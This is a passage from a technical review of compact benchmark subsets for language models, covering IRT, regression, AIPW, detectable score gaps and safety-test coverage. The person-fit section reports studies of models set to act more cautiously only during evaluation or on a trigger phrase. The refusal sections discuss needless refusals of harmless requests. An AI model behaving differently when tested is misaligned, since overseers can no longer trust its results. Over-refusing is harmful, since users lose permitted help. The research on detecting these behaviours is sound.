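For stronger models, every method except AIPW did worse on average than the plain average. AIPW, which corrects its predictions using the new model's own results on a random sample, beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. Its gain was only about what a third more random items would provide. With 200 items per target, the gain fell to 12% for similar models and 2% for stronger ones. Several of these benchmarks have only a few hundred items, so a sample of 200 leaves few results to predict.

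When source and target models are similar, ridge regression can save about half the runs compared with a plain average. In Zhang and colleagues' results, ridge regression on 50 items had an average error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for a plain average of 100 random items. Ridge regression on 100 items and a plain average of 200 both had an error of 2.1. These figures do not quite support the paper's conclusion that a plain average with twice as many items beats every other method, even for similar models. However, a developer who is unsure whether the next model will resemble the old ones can double the sample and get nearly the same accuracy without relying on that similarity.

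### Why stronger models cause large errors

Ridge regression gives a weight of zero to any item that every source model failed, because the item's score does not vary among them. If a stronger model passes such an item, the model's predicted score does not rise. The number of these items grows in proportion to the size of the random sample, which helps explain why running 200 items instead of 50 improved ridge regression so little. The two IRT methods lost less accuracy, perhaps because item curves predict a higher pass rate on hard items as ability rises.

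Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the errors depend on how closely a target resembles the source models. They define the similarity of two models as

(c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the share of items on which both pass or both fail, and c_exp is the share expected if their results were unrelated. In the running example, the two versions have the same result on 87% of the items. With pass rates of 70% and 73%, unrelated models would agree on 0.70 × 0.73 + 0.30 × 0.27 = 59%. The similarity is therefore (0.87 − 0.59)/(1 − 0.59), or about 0.68.

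For each target, they averaged this similarity over all the source models. They divided the target's error by √(p(1 − p)), where p is its true score, because scores near 0% or 100% are easier to estimate. For almost every method except the plain average, less similar targets tended to have larger errors. With ridge regression, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. This correlation is fairly weak, so low similarity is a warning sign but does not predict the size of the error.

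AIPW also became less accurate for models unlike the source models, because poor predictions of their answers remove less noise. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 images had a smaller average error than a plain average over 100, but the plain average was more accurate for the target models least like the source models.

A developer can partly check for this problem before using a prediction. If the new version scores higher on a random compact set than any source model did, the regression has to extrapolate, and the plain average or AIPW is safer.

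### New families, later models and few source models

Bowyer and colleagues repeated the test for stronger models on seven leaderboard suites, using 30 source models and 10% of the items. They also held out a whole model family, such as Qwen or Llama, on six of the suites. Their own method combines selected items with kernel ridge regression.

| Method | Error, similar models | Error, stronger models | Error, new family | τ, similar models | τ, stronger models | τ, new family |
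|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected items, kernel ridge | 1.5 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| gp-IRT | 1.9 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Random items, plain average | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| AIPW | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Kernel ridge lost little accuracy on an unfamiliar model family, probably because most of that family's scores lay within the range of the source models' scores. Both its score estimates and its rankings were worse for models stronger than the source models. With a τ of 0.51, it put 24% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 12% for the plain average. The gap between the source models (the bottom half) and the new models (the top 30%) may have caused part of the problem, but the error was still 7.6 points when the source models came from the bottom 70%, which left no gap.

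For similar models, AIPW had a smaller score error than the plain average but the same τ, probably because it mostly removes error that the models share, which does not affect their ranking.

Splitting the models by date gives similar results. Ling and colleagues found that methods fitted to five older models estimated newer models' scores less accurately than random items did, though BestRand kept a small advantage. *MINCE* (Das, Patwari and colleagues, 2026) applied the published tinyBenchmarks set to seven open models, most of them newer than the set. The average error on MMLU was 5.3 points and the largest was 17. For models with these scores, averaging 100 random items would have given an error of about 3.7 points. Seven models are too few for a precise comparison, but the average error with tinyBenchmarks is well above the 2 points that Polo and colleagues measured in 2024.

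Having few source models is a problem even when the new models are similar to them. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), a study of large audio models, used 12 of 18 models to choose the items and tested on the other six. The plain average over random items had a correlation of about 0.89 with the full scores, averaged over subset sizes from 10 to 200 items. Ridge regression lowered the correlation to 0.85, and IRT made no difference. A developer with a dozen past versions probably won't get the 37% reduction in error that Zhang and colleagues found with at least 60 source models.

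### The smallest gap a subset can rank

None of these error figures directly tells a developer how far apart two versions must be before a subset can identify the better one. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, propose a measure for this. They group pairs of test models by the difference g between their full-suite scores, in steps of half a point. For each group, they calculate

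agreement(g) = P(the better model also scores higher on the subset, given a true gap of g).

The minimum detectable ability difference (MDAD) is the smallest g at which this agreement reaches 80%, counting ties on the subset as failures. Ability here means the full-suite score, so the measure does not depend on an IRT model.

The 80% threshold comes from power analysis, but this criterion is much easier to meet than a significance test. In the running example, with a true gap of 3 points, the better version scores higher 80% of the time with about 130 random items, whereas a significant result needs 1,125. When the gap equals the MDAD, there is still a one-in-five chance of choosing the wrong version or getting a tie.

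Yauney and colleagues tested four selection methods and two kinds of random sampling on MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They used 300 source models and 50 test models, and averaged over 50 random splits. With 10 items, Anchor Points did best, but its MDAD was still 3 points on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro and 6 or more on GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard. The paper's abstract gives 4 points for BIG-Bench Hard instead. On MMLU, the MDAD was 12.5 points for tinyBenchmarks and 20 for random items.

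The advantage of selecting items shrank as the sets grew. The table gives the MDAD in points on MMLU-Pro from a longer run of 100 splits, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| Random items | 6.6 ± 0.9 | 4.4 ± 0.6 |
| Anchor Points | 4.1 ± 1.2 | 3.7 ± 0.9 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 5.2 ± 0.8 | 3.7 ± 0.6 |

At about 250 items, every method had an MDAD of 2 points or less on the three larger suites, and random sampling was competitive with the others. With 1,000 items, Anchor Points was the worst method, probably because its clusters were very unequal in size. 47% of the clusters contained a single item, and the largest tenth covered half of the suite.

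Adding source models usually helped less than running slightly more items. Yauney and colleagues also checked whether the chosen items predicted results well only on the suite they came from. They chose each subset from one half of a suite and compared its rankings with those on the unused half. On the three larger suites, the MDAD rose by at most half a point. It rose by up to 1.2 points when they chose a separate subset for each subject.

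These experiments split the models at random, so they do not test subsets on models stronger than the source models. The advantage of Anchor Points at 10 items may not hold for stronger models.

### How rank correlation hides close pairs

Many pairs of models on a leaderboard have scores that are far apart, and even a very small subset ranks most of these pairs correctly. Suppose 60% of pairs differ by more than 10 points, and the subset ranks 99% of them correctly. Another 25% differ by 4 to 10 points, and the subset ranks 85% of those correctly. The remaining 15% differ by less than 4 points, and it ranks 60% of those correctly. Overall, about 90% of pairs are in the right order and τ is 0.79, although the subset does little better than chance on the closest pairs.

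This also makes rank correlations hard to compare across suites. With 10 items, Yauney and colleagues found that Anchor Points had a τ of 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard and 0.43 on GPQA, but it needed a gap of about 6 points between models on both. The models' scores ranged from 25% to 75% on BIG-Bench Hard and from 21% to 45% on GPQA, so GPQA had more pairs of models with close scores.

Successive versions of one model usually have similar scores. The closest equivalent in this study is a group of 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters. Most of them scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro, and 51% of the pairs differed by 5 points or less. With 25 items, every method had an MDAD of at least 5 points, so Yauney and colleagues conclude that the subset was unlikely to rank these pairs reliably. It would still rank many of them correctly, but with less than the required 80% probability.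 Even with 1,000 items, most methods had an MDAD of 2 points, and 21% of the pairs differed by 2 points or less.

The best model in a group is easier to identify because its score is further from most of the others. With 25 items, about two thirds of the top model's comparisons had gaps above the MDAD, compared with one third for a model in the middle. A stable first place on a leaderboard therefore does not show that the subset can separate two similar versions of a model.

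A method with larger score error can still be better at ranking models. With 100 items from MMLU-Pro, Anchor Points estimated scores less accurately than random sampling but could rank pairs of models with closer scores.

### When a small set is enough

Small sets can still be useful for coarse screening, such as checking whether a training run has failed or whether a large model clearly beats a small one. Yauney and colleagues compared models of about 7 billion parameters with models of about 70 billion on MMLU-Pro. In 93.1% of these pairs, the scores differed by at least 5 points, a gap large enough for every method to rank the models correctly with 100 items. They accept that even 10 well-chosen items can give a general sense of a model's performance.

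Bowyer and colleagues defend prediction methods for the narrower purpose of tracking training runs and comparing experimental variants that are not at the frontier. In these cases, new models resemble the source models, and a regression can lower the error substantially without more runs. Their results support this, including for new model families, as long as the new models' scores stay within the range of the source models' scores. But a developer cannot be sure in advance that they will, particularly when a change is meant to produce an unusually large improvement.

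When a new model has answered very few prompts, almost any information from earlier models helps predict its score. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares the text of the new model's answers with saved answers from earlier models, and predicts its score from the scores of the models that answered most similarly. The earlier models need not have answered the same prompts, because the method also uses answers to similar ones. On 18 HELM tasks, combining this prediction with other estimates reduced the error from 29 points to 13 with one prompt per task, and from 9.2 to 7.3 with eight. On a second collection of 16 tasks, the error with eight prompts fell from 8.1 points to 5.0.

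These are large improvements, but an error of 5 to 7 points is acceptable only for rough screening. The supporting theory also assumes that new models come from the same distribution as the old ones, which is not true of much stronger models.

### Choosing a set size for a 2-point gap

A developer can choose the size of a random subset by simulation, as Das and colleagues did with full results from seven models. At each candidate size, they drew 10,000 random subsets and recorded each subset's largest score error across the seven models. They found the error that 95% of the subsets stayed below, and stopped increasing the size when the next step reduced this error by less than 1 point. They chose 250 of the 541 prompts in IFEval (a test of following instructions), 400 of the 1,319 in GSM8K and 1,500 of the 14,042 in MMLU. At these sizes, stratified and clustered samples were no more accurate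 than simple random ones.

The stopping rule does not guarantee a particular precision. The 95% limit was 2.3 points on MMLU but 4.5 on IFEval, and the result depends on the step size, which was 500 items for MMLU and 50 for IFEval. It is better to decide first what gap matters, then calculate how many items are needed to detect it.

Suppose the developer wants to compare two versions on the 5,000-item suite and cares about gaps of 2 points or more. The old version's answers are on file, and both versions will use the same random items. Let V be the variance of the paired difference, which is the disagreement rate minus 0.02². To rank the versions correctly with a given probability, the set needs about

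n₀ = z²V/0.02² + 1/0.02

items, where z is 0.84 for a probability of 80% and 1.64 for 95%. The last term adds 50 items to allow for ties. The finite-suite correction then reduces n₀ to n₀/(1 + n₀/5,000).

With a disagreement rate of 13%, V is 0.1296. For a probability of 80%, n₀ is 230 + 50 = 280, which the correction reduces to 265. For a significance test with 80% power, z is 2.8 and the tie term drops out. The table also includes disagreement rates of 6% and 22%, which roughly span the middle half of Singh's comparisons between compressed models and their originals.

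| Disagreement rate | Right order, 80% probability | Right order, 95% probability | Significant result, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 150 | 420 | 950 |
| 13% | 265 | 790 | 1,685 |
| 22% | 405 | 1,185 | 2,315 |

The 265 items in the middle row are close to the 250 at which Yauney and colleagues found an MDAD of 2 points or less. Using the old version's recorded score as a correction, with the best coefficient, would reduce the 1,685 items to about 1,480. To draw a conclusion about prompts of this kind in general, the developer should leave out the finite-suite correction. Leaving it out raises the numbers in the middle row to about 280, 930 and 2,540.

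The developer can estimate the disagreement rate from past updates, then check the chosen size on pairs of earlier versions that differ by about 2 points. A set of 265 items is too small if random sets of that size rank these pairs correctly much less than 80% of the time. The check should include the kinds of change the developer expects to make. Das and colleagues tested a version of the small model Phi-4-mini that stores its weights at lower precision. It scored 13 points below the original on the full IFEval suite, but 23 points below on the 250 chosen prompts. The subset's estimate for the compressed model was 8 points too low, more than three times the standard error of a random sample that size. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the developer should first check that both runs used the same settings.

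If the developer has ten candidate versions, running 265 items on each takes 2,650 runs. The best candidate may narrowly lose this first test, so it is safer to keep the top three and run each on another 1,685 items. The total is about 7,700 runs, compared with 50,000 for running all ten on the full suite. The second test should use new items, because the top candidates probably scored higher on the first 265 partly by luck.

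## Checking which behaviours the subset misses

A small subset can estimate the average score well and still leave out the prompts that a new version of the model now gets wrong. This matters most for safety tests, where a few bad answers can be worse than a drop of several points in the average. Researchers have shown that very small safety tests can rank models, but this doesn't show that such tests can find what an update has broken.

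### How small a safety test can be

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, researchers tried adaptive testing and fixed subsets on six safety benchmarks, each with results from 29 to 82 models. They repeatedly set ten models aside, fitted the item curves to the rest (the source models) and checked how closely a few items reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of the ten. The table gives the number of adaptively chosen items at which the rank correlation first reached 0.90. It also gives the correlation for two other sets of the same size: a fixed set chosen to reduce the source models' standard errors, and the better of two random baselines.

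| Benchmark | Items in full | Adaptive items | Adaptive correlation | Fixed-set correlation | Random correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
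| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Adaptive selection removed at least 80% of the items on five of the six benchmarks, but on HarmBench randomly chosen items did just as well. On SafetyBench, random items reached a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 items, while adaptive selection had not reached it with 3,000. Only 19 models were left to fit curves for SafetyBench's 11,435 items, so the curves may have been poorly estimated.

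If ten models swapped places in five neighbouring pairs, every model would have the wrong rank and the correlation would still be 0.94. Many of the models here had similar scores. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models gave a safe response to more than 95% of the prompts. A model that scores 95.7% gives 43 unsafe responses out of 1,000, while a model that scores 99.9% gives one. On a random set of 51 prompts, the model that scores 95.7% has a 10% chance of giving no unsafe responses.

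In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran 192 chat models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items. The benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, answers harmless requests that look harmful, and tells the truth. The researchers found three broad abilities behind the scores and built a 25-item test for each. In each of 20 random splits, they chose the items using three quarters of the models and tested them on the rest. They compared these tests with random sets that took the same number of items from each benchmark and used the same method to predict the full score, so only the choice of items differed. The table gives root mean squared errors, which resemble the MAE but give large errors more weight.

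| Ability | Error, selected items (points) | Error, random items (points) | Rank correlation, selected | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 4.7 | 6.2 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 4.1 | 4.8 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 6.5 | 6.7 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

A companion post, also titled *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), describes the errors as about 5% of a standard deviation. The rankings would have been almost perfect if the errors were that small. They were not, so the figures are more likely to be points on a 100-point scale.

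Selecting items adaptively instead of at random helps most in tests that are too short to cover many behaviours. With ten adaptively chosen items, the error on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard was 18–34% lower than with ten random ones. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

### Similar scores with different answers

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared all 8,911 pairs among 134 of their models. They counted a pair as separable if a 40-item test on at least one benchmark could tell the two models apart. Only 41 pairs were not separable, but the models in those pairs disagreed on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the suite. If two models that disagreed on 1,052 items had equal total scores, each would pass 526 items that the other failed. In 24 of the 41 pairs, the models were snapshots or size variants from the same developer.

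Some of this disagreement is noise. When the researchers reran a model, its results changed on a median of 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items, where a stable classifier scores the responses. The median was 25% on TruthfulQA, where a small change in wording can push a response across the scoring threshold. If the other benchmarks are as stable as Do-Not-Answer, noise would produce about 320 disagreements across the suite. The most similar pair in the study disagreed on 284 items, so those two models may behave identically. A median of 1,052 disagreements is much too high for noise alone.

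Offsetting changes also appear when a developer edits a prompt without changing the model. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 rewrite the instructions for two smaller models and compared the results on test items before and after the rewrite. The table shows four of their nine cases.

| Test | Model | Test items | Items fixed | Items broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
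| Hearsay law | GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| MMLU, six subjects | GPT-4o-mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | +8 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | +10 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 10 | 0 | +10 |

On the hearsay test, 17 results changed, but the net change was only one item. On MMLU, 54 items changed, for a net gain of eight. The last two rows have the same net gain, but only one of the edits broke any items. Mitra and Mahmud ran each prompt once at temperature zero, so some changes may again be noise. Cacioli compared Llama versions using ten answers per question and found the same pattern after allowing for noise.

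A developer can also use the same paired answers to count fixed and broken items separately. In the running example, the developer would report that the score rose by 3 points, with 8% of the items improving and 5% getting worse. These counts measure how much behaviour changed, but the developer still has to read the broken items to learn whether they have anything in common.

### One score for opposed behaviours

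Suppose half of a suite's prompts are harmful requests that the model should refuse and half are harmless requests that it should answer. An update makes the model more cautious, so it refuses another 10% of each kind. The average score stays the same, even on the full suite. Scoring the two halves separately shows both changes. With 50 prompts of each kind, and no responses changing in the opposite direction, each 10-point change has a standard error of about 4 points.

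Some real safety benchmarks are negatively correlated in this way. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying quantities that explain the correlations. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests, were between −0.67 and −0.77. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. The best number of factors was two or three, depending on the statistical criterion, but never one.

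Averaging benchmarks that reward opposite behaviours also makes the result harder to estimate from a few items. For the plain average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, 25 adaptively chosen items gave a rank correlation of 0.79 with the full result. When the researchers reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score, so that refusing raised all three scores, the correlation rose to 0.96. But the reversed average measures how strict a model is and counts needless refusals as good, so a developer who used it as a safety score would reward a model for refusing everything. Keeping two scores, one for refusing harmful requests and one for avoiding needless refusals, avoids both problems.

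Item selection can remove all the prompts that test one side of the trade-off. In a fit with a single ability, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had average loadings of about +0.9, while OR-Bench-Hard had −0.64. A developer who takes a negative discrimination as a sign of a wrong answer key would throw out many of the prompts that test for needless refusals. If the fit allows only positive discriminations, it pushes the discriminations of those prompts towards zero, so selecting items by information leaves them out.

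Even a single benchmark can mix several behaviours. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 81 language models on 398 HarmBench items. Some items are direct harmful requests, some place the request in a longer context and some ask for copyrighted text. The best statistical model with one ability per language model predicted held-out results with a log-loss of 0.322, and using a separate ability for each type of item reduced this to 0.258. Abilities on direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, but their correlations with ability on copyright items were only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a language model reproduces a copyrighted text depends mostly on what it memorised in training. When they removed the copyright items, separating the other two types still improved the predictions slightly.

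They also found 13 items on which OpenAI and Anthropic models of equal overall ability had clearly different pass rates. When they matched the models by ability on the same type of request, only one such item remained. The groups contained 21 and 11 models, and the matching used the same items being tested, so real differences between the developers may remain. Still, a single ability estimate would have predicted the results on those 13 items badly for one group or the other.

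Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) reaches similar conclusions from a different set of 100 models and 16 benchmarks. The fit recovered two main abilities, safety and general reasoning, without labels for what each benchmark was meant to measure. HarmBench's copyright items again followed a different pattern from the rest. Scores on BBQ, a social bias test that developers usually count as a safety test, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and −0.06 with safety.

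WildJailbreak, another of these benchmarks, has 2,250 prompts, of which 250 are harmless requests that test for needless refusals. Ai2 found that results on the harmless requests were more closely related to general reasoning than to safety. A random set of 25 prompts contains fewer than three harmless requests on average and has a 5% chance of containing none. With ten prompts, that chance is about 31%.

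### How often a random set misses a rare failure

Suppose an update breaks f of the N items in a suite, and the developer runs k items at random. The chance that the set contains none of the broken ones is

(N − f choose k)/(N choose k) ≈ (1 − k/N)^f.

If 20 of 5,000 items break, a random set of 100 items has a probability of 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, of missing all of them. For a random set of 500, the probability is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. The table shows how these probabilities change with the number of broken items.

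| Broken items out of 5,000 | Chance of missing all, 100 items | Chance of missing all, 500 items | Chance of missing all, 1,000 items | Items for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 2,250 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 690 |
| 100 | 0.13 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 150 |

Twenty broken items lower the full-suite score by 0.4 points. In the running example, the paired difference on 100 items has a standard error of 3.6 points, so comparing averages at that size would not reveal the drop. Even a method that estimated the full-suite score exactly could fail to reveal the broken items.

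These probabilities assume that the new version fails a broken item every time. If it fails in only one answer out of four, the probability that a single run of 500 items contains no failure is 0.975²⁰, or 0.60. Even when a run does contain a failure, the developer may not notice it. In the running example, a set of 100 items contains about five that got worse for various reasons, and one dangerous answer among them is easy to overlook unless someone reads all five.

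For much rarer failures, random sampling becomes impractical. To estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error a tenth of that size, a developer would need about ten million runs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, reduced the number of runs needed by exploiting the way failures cluster. They varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. On one problem, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, occurred when a particular fraction in the problem was set to 2/7.

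Their method starts with random versions of a problem and records which values appear in the versions the model fails. It then draws those values more often and repeats the process. To keep the estimated failure rate unbiased, it weights each result by P/Q, where P is the original probability of selecting that version and Q is the new one. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling to reach the same precision. It also distinguished between models that all scored above 99.9%, such as two whose failure rates on one problem were 0.025% and 0.061%.

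The method needs some observed failures to start from. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem on which failures were too rare to detect within their budget. The method also requires prompts that a developer can vary systematically, which is easier for arithmetic than for requests for dangerous advice.

### Why selecting informative items can make this worse

Analysts usually drop the items that every source model passed, so the subset can miss a new fault on those items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reduced their suite from 5,255 items to 5,067 by removing unanswered items and items without any variation. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* uses a cut-off of 0.01 for the variance across models. With 82 models or fewer, this removes exactly the items on which all models agreed.

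Suppose every source model passed the same 1,000 of the 5,000 items, and an update makes the developer's model fail 20 of those. A random set of 100 items has a 33% chance of including at least one of the 20, but a set chosen only from the other 4,000 items can't include any, however large it is. If the developer estimates the omitted results from item curves or adds the 1,000 items back as passes, the estimate will count all 20 failures as passes.

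Items that are merely very easy for the new model rank only slightly higher, near the bottom of the list. For a model of ability 1, an item with a = 1.5 and b = −3 has a predicted pass rate of 99.75% and a Fisher information of 0.006. An item with the same a whose difficulty matches the model's ability has 0.56, about a hundred times as much. The calculation assumes that the item's curve holds for the new model. A new fault breaks that assumption, so the formula doesn't include the value of finding one.

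Whole benchmarks can look uninformative in this way. Stewart and colleagues examined four sets of harmful prompts in HELM Safety, a public safety leaderboard. The average pass rate was 92% to 94% on three of them, and the researchers could study only the fourth, HarmBench, item by item. They note that the other three may still measure refusal well in weaker models. An update that damages a model's safety training could make it one of those weaker models. *Are We Testing Too Much?* suggests that benchmark designers release revised versions without "overly easy" items. That would help to tell strong models apart, but a developer checking for behavioural regressions should keep the easy items.

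In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) took items that an old version had answered correctly and tested whether it had been less confident on those the new version got wrong. Suppose we randomly pair an item the new version got wrong with one it still got right. If the old version's confidence were unrelated to the new errors, it would be lower on the wrongly answered item in half of such pairs. Across five updates within model families, it was lower in 74–84% of pairs on MMLU-Pro, 54–68% on school mathematics and 44–64% on HumanEval, a programming test.

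The old version's confidence is a useful guide to which multiple-choice questions an update may break. It is close to useless for code, though each update broke only 10 to 17 HumanEval items, so the code figures are rough. None of these tests measured safety, and one model being confident on an item is different from all earlier models getting it right. Still, the results give little support for assuming that an update won't break items that looked easy.

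Selecting typical items carries a similar risk. In *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose tasks for repeated tests of coding agents. They grouped tasks by past success or failure, compared the agent's recorded steps on each, and kept the tasks closest to the centre of each group. With 10% of the tasks, the median error in the overall success rate was below 5 points. The worst-case error was 38–46% lower than with an unlucky draw of the best random method.

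They judged the method by the overall success rate and did not report how many broken tasks it caught. If an update breaks 20 of 500 tasks and fixes none, the score falls by 4 percentage points, which is within the error they accept. Choosing the most typical tasks also leaves out unusual ones. That makes the average more stable, but an unusual task may be the only one that uses a faulty tool or a rare file format.

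Ai2 warns that someone could use estimates of which safety questions are most informative to deliberately remove those questions, producing a weaker test that an unsafe model would pass. An outside reviewer who receives only the score from a shortened test should therefore ask how its questions were chosen and what the full suite contained.

### Safeguards and their limits

The simplest safeguard is to run a minimum number of items for each behaviour. Suppose the 20 broken items all belong to a category of 100, such as requests about self-harm. A random set of 100 items from the whole suite includes about two from this category. If the developer always runs ten from it, the chance of missing the fault falls from 67% to about 10%. Running 20 lowers it to below 1%, and the developer can then expect four failures in one category, which are much easier to notice than one. The developer then has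 to weight the overall score as described for stratified sampling.

Quotas also improve coverage of behaviours that a pooled selection would under-represent. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues spread one 25-item test over all eight benchmarks, the rank correlation for TruthfulQA was 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the test devoted to truthfulness. Quotas by difficulty had mixed results in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. Requiring equal numbers of items from four difficulty bands raised the correlation from 0.82 to 0.91 on SafetyBench but lowered it from 0.90 to 0.84 on SimpleSafetyTests.

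Quotas require many prompts when there are many categories. AIR-Bench divides its prompts into 314 kinds of risk, with about 18 prompts each. A subset with one prompt per category would already need 314 prompts, and one with ten per category would take more than half of the benchmark. The developer has to merge categories or accept weak coverage of most of them. A quota also doesn't help detect a fault that cuts across the categories, such as unsafe answers to any request written in a particular format.

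Some prompts may be important enough to run every time, such as requests where one bad answer could cause serious harm and prompts that exposed faults in earlier versions. The developer should check each result individually, because an average would hide a single failure. Collecting repeated answers to the same prompt helps when failures are intermittent. If a model fails a critical prompt one time in ten, the developer needs 29 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Even after 300 answers without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 1%.

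A fixed list of critical prompts mostly covers failures that someone has already thought of. Developers see the results after every change and may adjust the model until it passes these prompts without fixing the underlying behaviour. The clustering that Kim and colleagues found also shows that a model can pass one version of a problem and fail another that differs by one number. Writing several variants of each critical prompt and picking among them at random makes the check harder to pass by accident.

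Part of the compact set should be drawn at random for each run from the whole suite, including the items that every source model passed. If a developer runs 100 new random items each time without repeating any, the probability of missing a fault that affects 20 of 5,000 items is 0.67 after one run, 0.12 after five and 0.01 after ten. On average, the first broken item turns up in the third run. A fixed set that misses the fault once will keep missing it. The developer can still make paired comparisons when the items change, as long as they have the old version's answers to the full suite.

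Rotation finds a fault only if the fault persists, and may find it several versions too late. It also makes unpaired comparisons between successive versions' scores noisier. A reasonable compromise is to keep part of the subset fixed to track the score and rotate the rest to find faults. *Are We Testing Too Much?* likewise recommends random coverage to protect against weak selection signals, and direct testing of tasks that the selection method does not support.

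### Testing for unexpected response patterns

If a model fails items that should be easy for it and passes harder ones, its total score may look normal while its response pattern does not. Person-fit statistics measure this. They compare l, the log-likelihood of all the results at the model's estimated ability, with what the item curves predict:

l_z = (l − expected value of l)/(standard deviation of l).

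A strongly negative value means that the pattern is unlikely for a model of that ability.

Suppose a test has 20 easy items, each with a predicted pass rate of 95%, and 20 hard ones, each with a predicted pass rate of 50%. A model that passes 19 easy items and 10 hard ones matches the prediction, so its l_z is 0. Another model passes 14 easy items and 15 hard ones. Its total is also 29, so under the Rasch model it has the same estimated ability, but its l_z is −5.1.

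All the evidence in this example comes from the easy items. When the predicted pass rate is 50%, a pass and a failure are equally likely, so neither is surprising. A compact set of the most informative items, whose pass rates are near 50%, is therefore almost useless for this check, and the developer has to add easy and hard items.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested person fit on models told to behave with extra caution during an evaluation. They used 196 direct requests from HarmBench and set the threshold to flag 10% of ordinary models. The test flagged 90% of the runs in which the extra caution applied only to a model's weakest category, and 97% of those in which it applied only to prompts with a trigger phrase. But it flagged only 35% of the runs in which the model was more cautious on every prompt, because such a model looks like an ordinary one with higher ability.

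A second check compared the ability estimate from 40 items with the model's earlier estimate and flagged 84% of those uniform changes. Together, the two checks found 94–97% of the altered runs of each kind. The researchers changed the models' behaviour with instructions, and they caution that a model trained to behave differently under evaluation might be harder to detect.

Comparing saved answers item by item is more sensitive than comparing abilities. On TruthfulQA, the answers from one model accessed through an online service differed from its answers two months earlier on 33.6% of items, while the researchers expected about 2% from resampling. The service had probably changed the model or how it ran. But repeated runs on TruthfulQA typically differed on 25% of items, so a developer should measure the normal variation for the same model, items and scoring method before reporting a change.

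All these checks are designed to detect broad changes in the answers the developer has collected. They are unlikely to detect a fault that affects 20 of 5,000 items, and they cannot detect it if none of those items is in the subset. Running the full suite before release exposes such faults in the prompts it contains, if someone examines the results by category. *Are We Testing Too Much?* also notes that researchers often need full results for formal reporting, since leaderboards and earlier papers use them.

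### The full suite is also a sample

A defender of compact tests can reply that the full suite has the same weakness, since its 5,000 prompts are a tiny sample of what users will ask. If a fault affects one in 20,000 prompts of the kind in the suite, a random suite of 5,000 has a 78% chance of containing none of the affected prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say of their own short tests that reproducing a benchmark's score does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

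*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* argues that the main benefit of short tests is that developers can run them more often. A developer could test many training checkpoints, system prompts and compressed versions that would otherwise get no safety test. Smaller laboratories and independent auditors could also test more models. The paper adds that developers can use the savings to run a wider range of benchmarks. This may catch more faults than running every item of one benchmark, especially if many of its items test the same behaviour.

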